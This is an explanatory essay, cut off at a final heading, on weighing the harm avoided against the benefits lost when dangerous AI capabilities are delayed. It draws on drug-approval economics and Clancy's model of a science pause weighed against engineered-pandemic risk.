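# Counting the benefits lost when dangerous AI capabilities are delayed

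## What a delay costs and what it buys

An AI capability is dangerous when it would help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a virus deadlier. Companies and governments sometimes respond with a restriction, which is any rule or choice that limits who can use a capability or when. A restriction slows down misuse, but it also slows down people with good reasons to use the same capability, such as a chemist looking for a drug or an engineer looking for holes in her own company's software. The forgone benefit is the good that would have happened during the delay but now happens later or never.

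Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on its net delay value, which is the harm it avoids minus the benefits lost because of it, both measured in the same unit, usually money or years of life. Researchers have built several models to estimate this value. The researchers reach different answers, partly because they disagree about the danger and partly because they model delays to different things.

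### Why good and bad uses come together

Attackers and defenders of a computer system both have to start by finding its flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 without offering it for general use, is very good at finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker who knew about the flaw could crash any OpenBSD machine they could connect to. Anthropic told the maintainers about it, and they wrote a patch.

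Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do this. Its Frontier Red Team attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and reported that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. In one trial, the team ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into software repositories. Two earlier Claude models each caused only one crash at the third of five severity levels, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets.

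Biology is similar. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes capabilities that speed up the development of treatments and diagnostics but could also be used for harmful biological work. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers OpenAI's newest life-science model, lists medicinal chemistry among the tests of benefit and virology troubleshooting among the tests of risk. The two categories overlap, since one of the risk tests concerns the protein shell of adeno-associated virus, a virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into patients' cells.

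*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that good and bad techniques are so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He noted that military secrecy had kept some science separate for perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society, since defences might arrive in that time.

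Restrictions differ in how much of the good use they let through:

- A pause stops development itself.
- A developer can withhold a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it only on computers under its own control. It can then watch for misuse and cut users off, which it cannot do once people have their own copies.
- Safeguards make a model refuse some requests, whoever is asking.
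- Vetted access lifts some of those refusals for organisations that the developer has checked. OpenAI trained an earlier life-science model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions at all, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* names trusted access as the primary safeguard.
- Staged release widens the circle of users over time. If the first users are defenders, who get the capability before its general release, they have a defender-first window.

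Governments can add licences for building or distributing powerful models, and export controls on the chips that run them.

### Scarcity or resilience

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, sets out the case for keeping dangerous capabilities scarce in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, before rejecting its conclusion. The case starts from the fact that AI is getting better at coding and scientific research. At some point those skills could make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen. Enough people would try, nobody can reliably stop them at present, and one success might kill thousands or millions. The proposed conclusion is that the only way to manage the risk is to keep such models out of wide circulation. This policy is called nonproliferation, a term taken from the control of nuclear weapons.

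In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that policymakers should reject limits on who can build or obtain capable models. Because the knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread and costs keep falling, they argue, keeping the limits effective will require increasingly harsh enforcement. They also think such limits make society brittle. If many products rely on one closely guarded model, a flaw in it exposes them all, and if the weights leak, a country that relied on secrecy has few other defenses.

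In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) respond to the writer Derek Thompson, who holds that AI develops abilities its makers do not foresee and that this can justify stopping companies from selling some products. They object that such a ban burdens toolmakers and the public in order to stop a few attackers. They propose instead that society build resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, before the harm occurs. For example, suppliers would screen orders for synthetic DNA, which hinders bioterrorists whether or not they have used AI. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get AI-assisted security testing, and more organisations would pay outsiders to report flaws. Bernardi and colleagues (2024) made an early case for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing partly that limits on the spread of AI impede beneficial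 uses along with harmful ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. But they argue that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so the urgent task is to prepare. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect highly capable models to stay widely available, though they grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

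Toner builds her position on that gap, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance drops quickly, and a terrorist needs only a fixed level. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner therefore supports limited efforts to delay wide availability, provided that governments and companies use the time to harden infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. She warns that the buffer may be too short.

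All of this concerns people misusing AI. Toner says her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation looks appealing, perhaps necessary, to anyone who expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

### A simple account

A rough sum shows where the two sides part. It is this reference's own device and much cruder than the published models:

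*yearly net delay value = (1 − leak rate) × misuse harm − blocked share × benefit + value of lasting preparation*

Misuse harm is the damage the capability would do in a year if anyone could use it, and benefit is the good it would do under the same conditions. The leak rate is the share of misuse that goes ahead despite the restriction, because attackers steal the model, trick it or find another one. The blocked share is the share of legitimate use that the restriction stops.

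Take some invented figures: misuse harm of $4bn a year, benefit of $10bn and a leak rate of 50%. An official who counts misuse alone will report that the restriction gains $2bn a year. If it also blocks 30% of legitimate use, it forgoes $3bn of benefit and the net value is −$1bn. If it blocks only 10%, the net value is +$1bn. The sign changes at a blocked share of 20%. Other leak rates move the answer as follows, before any lasting preparation:

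| Leak rate | 10% of legitimate use blocked | 30% of legitimate use blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +$2bn | $0 |
| 50% | +$1bn | −$1bn |
| 75% | $0 | −$2bn |

Although the benefit in this example is two and a half times the harm, a restriction can still be worthwhile if it stops a much larger share of the harm than of the benefit. The share of the benefit it blocks is therefore worth measuring. Developers know that this share is not zero. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

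The preparation term can outweigh the other terms because preparation can keep preventing harm after the restriction ends. Suppose a one-year delay gives DNA suppliers time to install screening that then prevents $0.5bn of misuse a year for six years. That is worth $3bn, which turns the −$1bn case into +$2bn. The $3bn counts only if the suppliers would not have installed the screening anyway. If a government restricts a model and then does nothing to prepare, the term is zero.

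The formula's terms are not independent, since stricter vetting will usually lower the leak rate and raise the blocked share. Some of the legitimate users are defenders, so blocking them can increase misuse harm. The formula also treats harm as a steady yearly flow, which suits fraud or ransomware far better than a one-time catastrophe that no later policy can undo.

### Three different delays

Published models cover three different kinds of delay. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies delaying the release of one finished AI model when attackers and defenders may each find a substitute elsewhere. Clancy models a one-year pause in science and weighs the lost gains in income and health against new biological dangers. He does not include the danger from unaligned AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people now alive should want to wait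 for superintelligence, given that it might kill them all or cure ageing.

The forgone benefits are of different kinds. When a company withholds one model, researchers can often use an older model or a competitor's, so some of the benefit remains, as does some of the misuse. A halt to all science leaves no such substitute, and in Clancy's account, losing a year of discovery lowers incomes in every year after its effects arrive. In Bostrom's account, the main harm of waiting is that about 170,000 people a day die from ordinary causes and miss whatever superintelligent medicine could have done for them.

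A result about one delay can be badly misleading when applied to another. Bostrom finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. That does not support releasing a model that is skilled at virology, because Bostrom weighs the risk against centuries of healthy life, which no single virology model offers. Commey shows that a restriction can hold back defenders more than attackers, but this depends on attackers having alternatives, and a worldwide halt to superintelligence would remove those alternatives if governments could enforce it. Clancy's figures for a year of science do not show how much benefit is lost by withholding one model, because a laboratory without access to it carries on with its other methods.

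### The units of the count

All of these models use expected value to handle uncertain outcomes. They multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $100bn has an expected cost of $1bn. Adding up the results for every possible outcome of a policy gives a single figure that can be compared with another policy's.

The models describe how soon an event will happen with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it occurs. If the rate stays constant, the average wait is one divided by the rate. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and Bostrom calculates that a person who always kept that rate could expect to live around 1,400 years. Commey applies the same arithmetic to the spread of technology, where a group that acquires a substitute for a withheld AI model at a rate of 0.70 a year waits about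 1.43 years on average.

Discounting reduces the weight of future benefits and harms by a fixed percentage for each year until they occur. At a discount rate of 3%, $100 of benefit ten years away is worth about $74 today. One reason to discount is impatience, which economists call pure time preference. Clancy sees few ethical grounds for giving future people less weight. He discounts because past trends are less likely to hold the further ahead he looks.

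Lives also need a unit of measurement. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by how good it is, so two years at half of full health make one QALY. The value of a statistical life converts small risks of death into money. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10m to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10m. This figure measures what people would give up for slightly more safety, not the worth of any particular person.

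Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such tools can settle AI policy. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such records or rules, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits lost when a policy restricts AI, or the harm of limiting people's freedom on grounds that they can reasonably reject. This is a strong objection to putting a single figure on the value of a delay. It is a weaker objection to asking how high the blocked share could go before a delay did more harm than good, since people who reject a restriction because it gives up too much have already guessed at the answer.

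## Putting a number on delayed medicine and science

The last section assumed that a capability would do $10bn of good a year. To replace that invented figure with an estimate, an analyst needs to know how much good the capability would do, how much of that good people could achieve without it, when patients would benefit, and whether a delay would destroy the gain or only postpone it. Medicine is a good test case because economists have spent fifty years measuring the losses from delaying new drugs.

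### From a gain to the cost of a delay

Suppose a company withholds one biology model for a year, and the treatments in development in some field will give patients 100,000 QALYs a year once doctors are using all of them. If the whole field stopped work for that year, every treatment would arrive a year late and patients would lose 100,000 QALYs.

Researchers can keep working with their older tools during the delay. Suppose the model would have made them 20% faster. Over the year they do one year's worth of work at the old pace instead of 1.2, and once they get the model they need two months to catch up. The treatments arrive two months late, and about 16,700 QALYs are lost.

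Part of that delay may never reach patients. If hospitals can run only so many trials, and candidate drugs are already queuing for them, a drug that joins the queue two months later may lose no time. If half of the delay disappears this way, the loss falls to 8,300 QALYs. If patients would have waited ten years for the treatments anyway, a discount rate of 3% reduces the present value of that loss to about 6,200 QALYs. Using the value of the whole field as the loss from withholding the model would overstate it about sixteenfold.

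A delay before a long trial carries through to the end, whereas a queue would absorb it. If every drug needs five years of testing and the hospitals have room, a candidate that starts two months late finishes two months late. The length of the trials matters because later benefits are discounted more.

The example also assumes that every treatment arrives eventually. Society still benefits from a late treatment, though patients who die waiting do not, and the count above already includes them. When a company abandons a project, the loss is much larger because patients miss every year of benefit. Suppose the year without the model leads companies to drop projects worth 1,000 QALYs a year, only 1% of the total, and that doctors would have used those treatments for 20 years. After the same discounting, the loss is about 11,000 QALYs, well above the loss from all the delays, so an estimate that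 counts only late treatments can miss most of the harm.

### What a day's delay costs

The bluntest argument for hurrying is that each day of delay in reaching superintelligence kills 170,000 people, Bostrom's figure for the number who die each day. This argument concerns a far larger delay than withholding one model would cause.

However, a day's delay causes the deaths of the 170,000 people who die today only if AI would have prevented all of those deaths immediately. If the cures take ten years to arrive, these people die whether or not AI is a day late. The delay harms people who would have been among the first patients ten years from now.

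A lag between an AI capability and its medical benefits does not by itself reduce the number of deaths caused by a delay. If the whole timetable slips by a day, and AI would ultimately prevent every death, the extra deaths eventually add up to one day's worth. The toll is smaller if AI would prevent only some deaths, if ordinary medicine would have prevented the same deaths by then, or if researchers make up the lost day.

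An informal forum estimate instead puts a dollar value on the benefit of delay. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the population is rounded up to ten billion, each day of delay gives humanity about a billion expected days of life. The estimate prices a day of life at $0.50, roughly what a donor pays to save one through an effective charity, so a day's delay is worth about $0.5bn. That price is a weak point because it reflects what charities can buy, while people in rich countries pay far more to live a little longer. The estimate also leaves out any deaths that AI would have prevented during that day.

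Both arguments can go into one sum, measured in days of life so that no price is needed. The sum is this reference's own illustration. Postponing a 10% risk for 8 billion people by one day saves 0.8 billion expected life-days. Preventing 170,000 deaths, with 20 more years of life for each person, saves about 1.2 billion. Hurrying therefore wins if AI would prevent every death at once, and delay wins if AI would prevent few. The sign changes at the share of deaths given by:

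*break-even share = (risk × 8 billion) ÷ (170,000 × years gained per death prevented × 365)*

With these figures the share is about 64%. Other assumptions move it a long way:

| Years gained per death prevented | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 64% | delay always wins | delay always wins |
| 20 | 6% | 32% | 64% | delay always wins |
| 40 | 3% | 16% | 32% | 64% |

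The 64% break-even share is slightly too favourable to hurrying, because it includes the benefits of AI's medicine even in the 10% of cases where AI kills everyone. If the medicine arrives only in the other 90%, the share rises to about 72%. But if AI also stopped ageing, so that each person saved gained the centuries Bostrom assumes, it would need to prevent less than 1% of deaths to break even.

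If future lives count for less, it matters how long AI's medical advances take to arrive after AI itself. Suppose they take 15 years, and preventing a death counts for 3% less for each year of waiting. Then even preventing every death would only just match the value of the delay.

The calculation keeps the risk at 10% whether AI arrives today or tomorrow, but a delay is worth much more if people use it to make AI safer. In the case most favourable to hurrying, AI prevents every death at once and each person saved gains 20 years. If the average person alive has 40 years left, a year's delay would still break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.14 percentage points, from 10% to 9.86%. Two people who agree about the medicine can therefore disagree about the delay because they disagree about whether a year of safety research would lower the risk that much.

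### How soon AI could reach patients

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts that AI will deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That period begins once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means systems that outdo Nobel prizewinners in most fields and run as millions of copies. Delaying one of today's models would therefore delay the progress he describes only if it also delayed those systems.

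Amodei reasons from how biology has advanced. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a small number of scientists make most of these discoveries. Researchers had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that with more talent, biologists would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts they could make them a hundred times as fast, because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments cannot start until others finish.

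Amodei is also more hopeful about clinical trials than most people. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes many patients. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and he expects that other highly effective drugs could go from start to finish in about a year. Drugs against ageing would be harder to test because ageing takes decades, so he thinks researchers will need reliable biological markers of it.

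If Amodei is right, delaying powerful AI by a year would hold back something like a decade's worth of ordinary progress, but patients would still get each treatment one year late, not ten. Some of those treatments would have arrived without AI. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and at that pace they would drop by about 45% in 30 years. Crediting AI with every cancer death avoided over that period would therefore include many that ordinary research would have prevented.

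Bostrom thinks the systems that come just before superintelligence are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take more time to spread around the world. His main model nevertheless has death rates fall as soon as someone successfully launches superintelligence. That is a strong assumption, since a superintelligent drug designer would still need factories, doctors and willing patients. Amodei answers part of this worry by pointing out that people generally use new medicines once they exist, unlike some other technologies. His answer applies better to rich countries than poor ones, and he himself says that ending infectious disease worldwide depends on poverty and inequality.

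The most advanced evidence so far comes from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced on 9 September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval. The company calls it the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast patients lose lung capacity, and the researchers will also record how long the disease takes to worsen.

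No improvement in AI can shorten those 52 weeks. The result will be hard to convert into QALYs, because lung capacity only partly predicts how long and how well a patient lives. Rentosertib shows that AI can help bring a drug to the last stage of testing, but not how much later the drug would have arrived without AI, which is the figure an analyst needs.

Ten years is a reasonable lag to assume for a drug that someone starts designing today, and five would be optimistic. Amodei's figure of about one year applies only to drugs that work very well.

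### What slow drug approval has cost

Regulators hold back finished drugs, so most of the delay they cause reaches patients. A restriction on an AI model takes effect years earlier, by limiting one of the tools researchers use. Studies of drug approval are therefore more useful for their methods than for estimating the likely size of the benefits lost by restricting AI.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in several countries, the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs worked. Companies already had to show that the drugs were safe. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman used trends from before the law to forecast how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. He estimated that the law reduced the number from 41 a year to 16 (Mulligan, 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*).

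Peltzman then looked for a benefit that might make up for the missing drugs. If the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, sales of the drugs that got through should have held up better than sales of earlier drugs, but they did not. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective took a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases. Mulligan puts the US prescription market in recent years at $324bn, so such a tax would come to between $16bn and $32bn a year.

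The weak point is the forecast, because Peltzman blamed the law for the whole gap between it and what happened. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) lists other possible causes. Researchers might have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, who might have become more cautious regardless of the law. Better safety science had also made testing more expensive.

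Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where companies worked with the same science and had lived through the same scandal but did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which suggests that much of the American decline would have happened anyway. After further adjustments, the researchers estimated that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total rise. They meant this estimate to be cautious. They attributed none of the British decline to regulation, although Britain had introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and American rules also affected British companies that wanted to sell in the United States.

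Anyone measuring the effect of an AI restriction will need a comparison like this. If discoveries slow after a company withholds a model, the slowdown may have other causes, and the only way to tell is to compare the researchers who lost access with a similar group who kept it.

Peltzman could count the missing drugs but could not know which diseases they would have treated. Vaccines against COVID-19 do not have that problem, and Mulligan uses them to estimate what a six-month delay in approval would have cost the United States. His simpler method counts only deaths. He starts with a value of a statistical life of $9.8m and scales it down to $2.1m, because people who died of COVID-19 had about 4.1 quality-adjusted years left on average, compared with 19.1 in the general population. He then assumes 500,000 deaths a year and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them:

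*0.5 years × 500,000 deaths × $2.1m × 0.9 = $0.47 trillion*

His other method adds the cost of closed schools, lost work and everything else that people gave up to avoid infection. This raises the total to between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion, with a middle estimate of $1.11 trillion. About three quarters of that middle estimate comes from assuming that the vaccine would have raised private production by 5%. The trillion-dollar figure therefore depends more on how quickly the economy would have reopened than on how many lives the vaccine would have saved.

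Making and distributing a vaccine takes months, and some people wait to see how it works for others. Mulligan argues that delaying approval delays each of these stages by about the same amount, so slow adoption does not offset the delay. He adds that dangerous pandemics come only once or twice a century and that none came during the years Peltzman studied. One or two losses of $1.11 trillion per century average $11–22bn a year, which is close to the cost of Peltzman's tax in today's market. An estimate of a biology model's benefits could go wrong in the same way if it drew only on ordinary years, when nobody urgently needs a vaccine.

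Faster approval can also let harmful drugs through. From 1992, drug companies paid fees to the FDA in return for quicker reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the change saved between 180,000 and 310,000 life-years. They put the extreme upper limit on life-years lost at about 56,000, based on drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons.

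That limit may be too low. The published version of the analysis uses reports of side effects to attribute 1,349 deaths to the painkiller Vioxx. An estimate from the records of Kaiser patients implies about 39,000 to 62,000. If each of them lost five years of life, the deaths from this one drug would cancel the whole gain from faster reviews. Slower reviews might not have kept Vioxx off the market, so the 1992 change may not have caused those deaths. Still, the example shows how easily harm can be missed when a count relies on people to report it.

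Philipson has since helped write a report for Unleash Prosperity, a free-market policy group. According to Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, the report values a one-year cut in review times at more than $10 trillion. That is over 300 times the highest yearly cost that Peltzman's tax would imply today. But Peltzman's figure is a yearly cost after subtracting the benefits of regulation, while the newer figure covers medical devices as well as drugs and includes the extra research that faster approval might encourage. An advocate who wants a large estimate of the cost of delay can usually get one by counting more products and more years.

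Another approach is to calculate how cautious a regulator should be about each disease. The FDA normally accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one to find the threshold that would do the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the current rule. In an earlier version under the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) put the best threshold for cirrhosis of the liver at 16.6%.

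The threshold affects how long patients wait, because a looser one allows a smaller trial. If a trial keeps the usual 80% chance of detecting a drug that works, raising the threshold from 2.5% to 25% cuts the number of patients it needs by about 70%. But 250 of every 1,000 useless drugs would then pass, instead of 25.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The researchers assume that a drug has either one particular effect or none, and that an ineffective drug has harmful side effects. Before the trial begins, they also have to choose a probability that the drug works. Regulators have not adopted the method. The FDA has drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first approach in the draft is still to calibrate a trial to its false-positive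 rate.

The same reasoning applies to access to AI. A developer that makes every biologist wait equally long for a model may be too strict with a laboratory working on pancreatic cancer and too lenient with one studying a disease that already has good treatments.

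## A one-year pause in science weighed against engineered pandemics

Studies of drug approval count what patients lose by waiting for treatments, but not the risk that the research behind a treatment might also help somebody start a pandemic. Clancy counts both in his model of a one-year pause in all science, published in 2023 and revised in 2024. As a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he wanted to know whether funders should try to speed science up, so he used the pause as a thought experiment to estimate what the world would lose without one year of science.

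Clancy assumes that biology will eventually advance far enough for small groups, or even individuals, to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. This begins a period he calls the time of perils, in which everyone faces an extra yearly chance of death, *d*. Pausing science for a year delays the start of this period by a year.

### A parent's choice

Clancy starts with a simplified case in which a parent knows their child will be born just as the time of perils begins. The parent cannot prevent this period but can delay it by a year by stopping science for one year.

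If science continues, the child lives through one more dangerous year and has an extra chance *d* of dying in it. The child would lose a lifetime of wellbeing, *U*, and the grandchild, who would also have had *U*, would never be born. The expected cost is therefore 2*dU*. The gains from science arrive slowly, so only the grandchild receives them. Higher income raises the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by a proportion *x*, and longer life raises it by a proportion *y*. The parent is indifferent when the two sides are equal:

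*2d\*U = (x + y)U, so d\* = (x + y)/2*

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year. He assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so the extra income adds about 0.0025 units of wellbeing a year. A healthy year of life today is worth 2 units, which makes *x* 0.125%. For *y*, he uses world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. He credits science with 56% of that rise, which makes *y* 0.261%.

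The break-even risk is then about 0.2% a year, or roughly 16 million deaths at today's population. If the new danger would kill fewer people than that, the parent should let science continue. Clancy doubts that his values for *x* and *y* are wrong by more than a factor of two, so he gives a range of 0.1% to 0.4%. A parent who also cares about great-grandchildren should accept a higher risk, about 0.26% a year, because another generation enjoys the gains while the extra dangerous year happens only once.

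### The full model

In the full model, Clancy adds up the wellbeing of everyone on Earth in two futures, one with this year's science and one without it. Each living person's wellbeing in year *t* is:

*u(t) = 2 + ln(income in year t ÷ income today)*

He assumes that science and technology raise incomes by 1% a year. If science pauses for a year, growth eventually drops to 0.75% for one year.

Clancy estimates that these effects take 74 years to reach the average person in the world. Patent citations and productivity statistics both suggest that a discovery takes about 20 years to become useful technology in rich countries. Clancy adds 54 years for the technology to reach the average person, based on how far the world lags behind its richest countries. World life expectancy in 2019, for example, was about what the United States had reached in 1976. A new virus, by contrast, could spread around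 the world in weeks or months, and Clancy assumes the time of perils begins in 15 years.

The order matters because Clancy discounts for the chance that past trends stop holding, which he puts at about 2% a year. Most of that chance, 1.6 percentage points, comes from AI that transforms society. The rest covers other causes of extinction and the sort of break in economic growth that last happened in the 1930s. He assumes that once past trends stop holding, it no longer matters whether the world paused science, so the 2% works like a discount rate. The trends have about a 74% chance of lasting the 15 years until the danger starts, but only about a 22% chance of lasting the 74 years until the benefits arrive.

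### From a forecasting tournament to a yearly risk

Clancy estimates the danger using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in groups, and then each group of superforecasters joined a group of experts to debate again. By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance, and the median biological risk expert a 10.25% chance, that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100.

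Clancy converts these forecasts into a yearly risk of death. He first raises them slightly to exclude futures already transformed by AI or some other catastrophe. He then looks for a jump in the yearly rate of engineered pandemics that would fit the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. A doubling from 0.04% to 0.08% in about 2038 fits the superforecasters' forecasts well, while for experts the rate roughly triples from 0.18% to 0.58% in about 2037. Finally, he assumes that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of people kills 2% on average, and that a larger one short of extinction kills 20%.

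The superforecasters' estimates imply an extra 0.0021% risk of death a year, and the experts' imply 0.0385%. At today's population, those risks average about 170,000 and 3.1 million deaths a year, though most years would have none.

### What a year of science is worth

The world spends about $357bn a year on science, and Clancy expresses his results as the return on each of those dollars. A return of 100 means a dollar spent on science does 100 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000.

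| Treatment of health | No new danger | Superforecasters' risk | Experts' risk | Break-even yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 331 | 326 | 239 | 0.1545% |
| Realistic | 69 | 68 | 48 | 0.1315% |

In the simple version, a missing year of science permanently slows world population growth by a small amount. The effect compounds over centuries, and someone who is never born counts as much as someone who dies early. The realistic version fixes the number of births at 130 million a year, so science can add wellbeing only by making people richer or helping them live longer. Health gains also shrink as lifespans approach a ceiling of 120 years. Clancy prefers this version and settles on a return of about 60. He explains in *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, a summary he posted on a forum, that he had preferred 220 in the earlier version of the model.

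The size of the return therefore depends heavily on how health is modelled. The break-even risk falls by only about 15% between the two ways of modelling health, because the realistic version reduces both the value of science and the value of avoiding the danger. In both versions, the break-even risk is more than 60 times the superforecasters' estimate and at least three times the experts'. If engineered pandemics kill people but civilisation recovers afterwards, the pause does more harm than good.

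### How extinction changes the answer

A pandemic that killed everyone would also destroy whatever good the future held. Clancy adds this loss as a separate term, where *p* is the 98% yearly chance that past trends continue, *dₓ* is the yearly risk of extinction during the time of perils, and *V* is the value of the future after those trends end:

*value of a year of science = earlier result − dₓ × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p(1 − dₓ)) × V*

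The fraction in the middle is very close to 1 when extinction is unlikely, so the loss is roughly one year's risk of extinction multiplied by the value of the future.

Clancy measures the value of the future in years of present world welfare, meaning the wellbeing of everyone now alive for one year. In that unit, his estimated return on a year of science is about 8 days, given the experts' risk and realistic assumptions about health. The experts' forecasts imply an extinction risk of 0.02286% a year, or 1 in 4,375. If the future is worth 95 years of present welfare, a 1 in 4,375 chance of losing it is an expected loss of about 8 days, the same as the gain from a year of science. If the future is worth more than 95 years, the pause does more good than harm.

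| Yearly extinction risk | Break-even value of the future, simple health | Break-even value of the future, realistic health |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.00016% | 90,964 years | 18,967 years |
| Experts, 0.02286% | 472 years | 95 years |

To illustrate these numbers, Clancy imagines a future with a steady population and incomes growing by 1% a year. That future is worth 95 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, and about 19,000 years at 0.05%. At the experts' risk, anyone using a rate below 1.4% should therefore prefer the pause. At the superforecasters' risk, the rate would have to be below 0.05%, which is very low even for people who care a lot about later generations. At 0.2%, the rate another Open Philanthropy researcher used for the benefits of research, the future is worth about 1,750 years. That is enough to justify a pause at the experts' risk under either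 treatment of health, but far too little at the superforecasters' risk.

Some readers of Clancy's forum summary objected to constant discounting over such long periods. One argued that, at 1% a year, people 10,000 years ago should have given up our whole civilisation for a slightly better meal. Others replied that the discount reflects ignorance about the future, and that nobody then could have known they were making such a trade. The objection affects how people interpret the thresholds more than the thresholds themselves, since anyone can compare the 95 or 18,967 years with their own view of the future. The reader who gave the meal example also thought that even 100,000 years would be easy to exceed if humanity settled space, though this assumes that value grows in proportion to the number of people.

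Much therefore depends on whom to believe about extinction, and Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He gives three reasons:

- The tournament asked people to predict each other's forecasts as well as make their own. The superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who did it worst put it at 7%.
- People who worried most about AI also gave a higher chance of catastrophe from asteroids and volcanoes, 0.14% against 0.01% for those who worried least. This looks like general pessimism, and Clancy suspects that pessimists are more likely to become specialists in catastrophe.
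- In an older study, specialists had estimated the chances of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one.

None of these reasons is very strong. Predicting what other people think is a different skill from predicting pandemics, and a single attack is not much of a track record. The second reason seems the best of the three, because AI has no obvious connection to volcanoes.

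Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being right and the experts 25%. If the experts are right, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger depends on further discoveries in basic biology, and a 50% chance that faster science cannot reduce it. Multiplying 25% by 50% and 50% again gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

He declines to turn this into an expected value because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. If one is calculated anyway, using a 6% chance that the experts' extinction risk is correct and his preferred return of 60, the pause is worthwhile if the future is worth more than about 1,900 years of present welfare. Many people would say it is. The calculation leaves out the lives that faster science might save by making extinction less likely, so 1,900 is probably too low. Still, a 94% chance that the experts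 are wrong doesn't settle the matter, because the other 6% contains nearly all of the possible loss.

### When a pause comes too late

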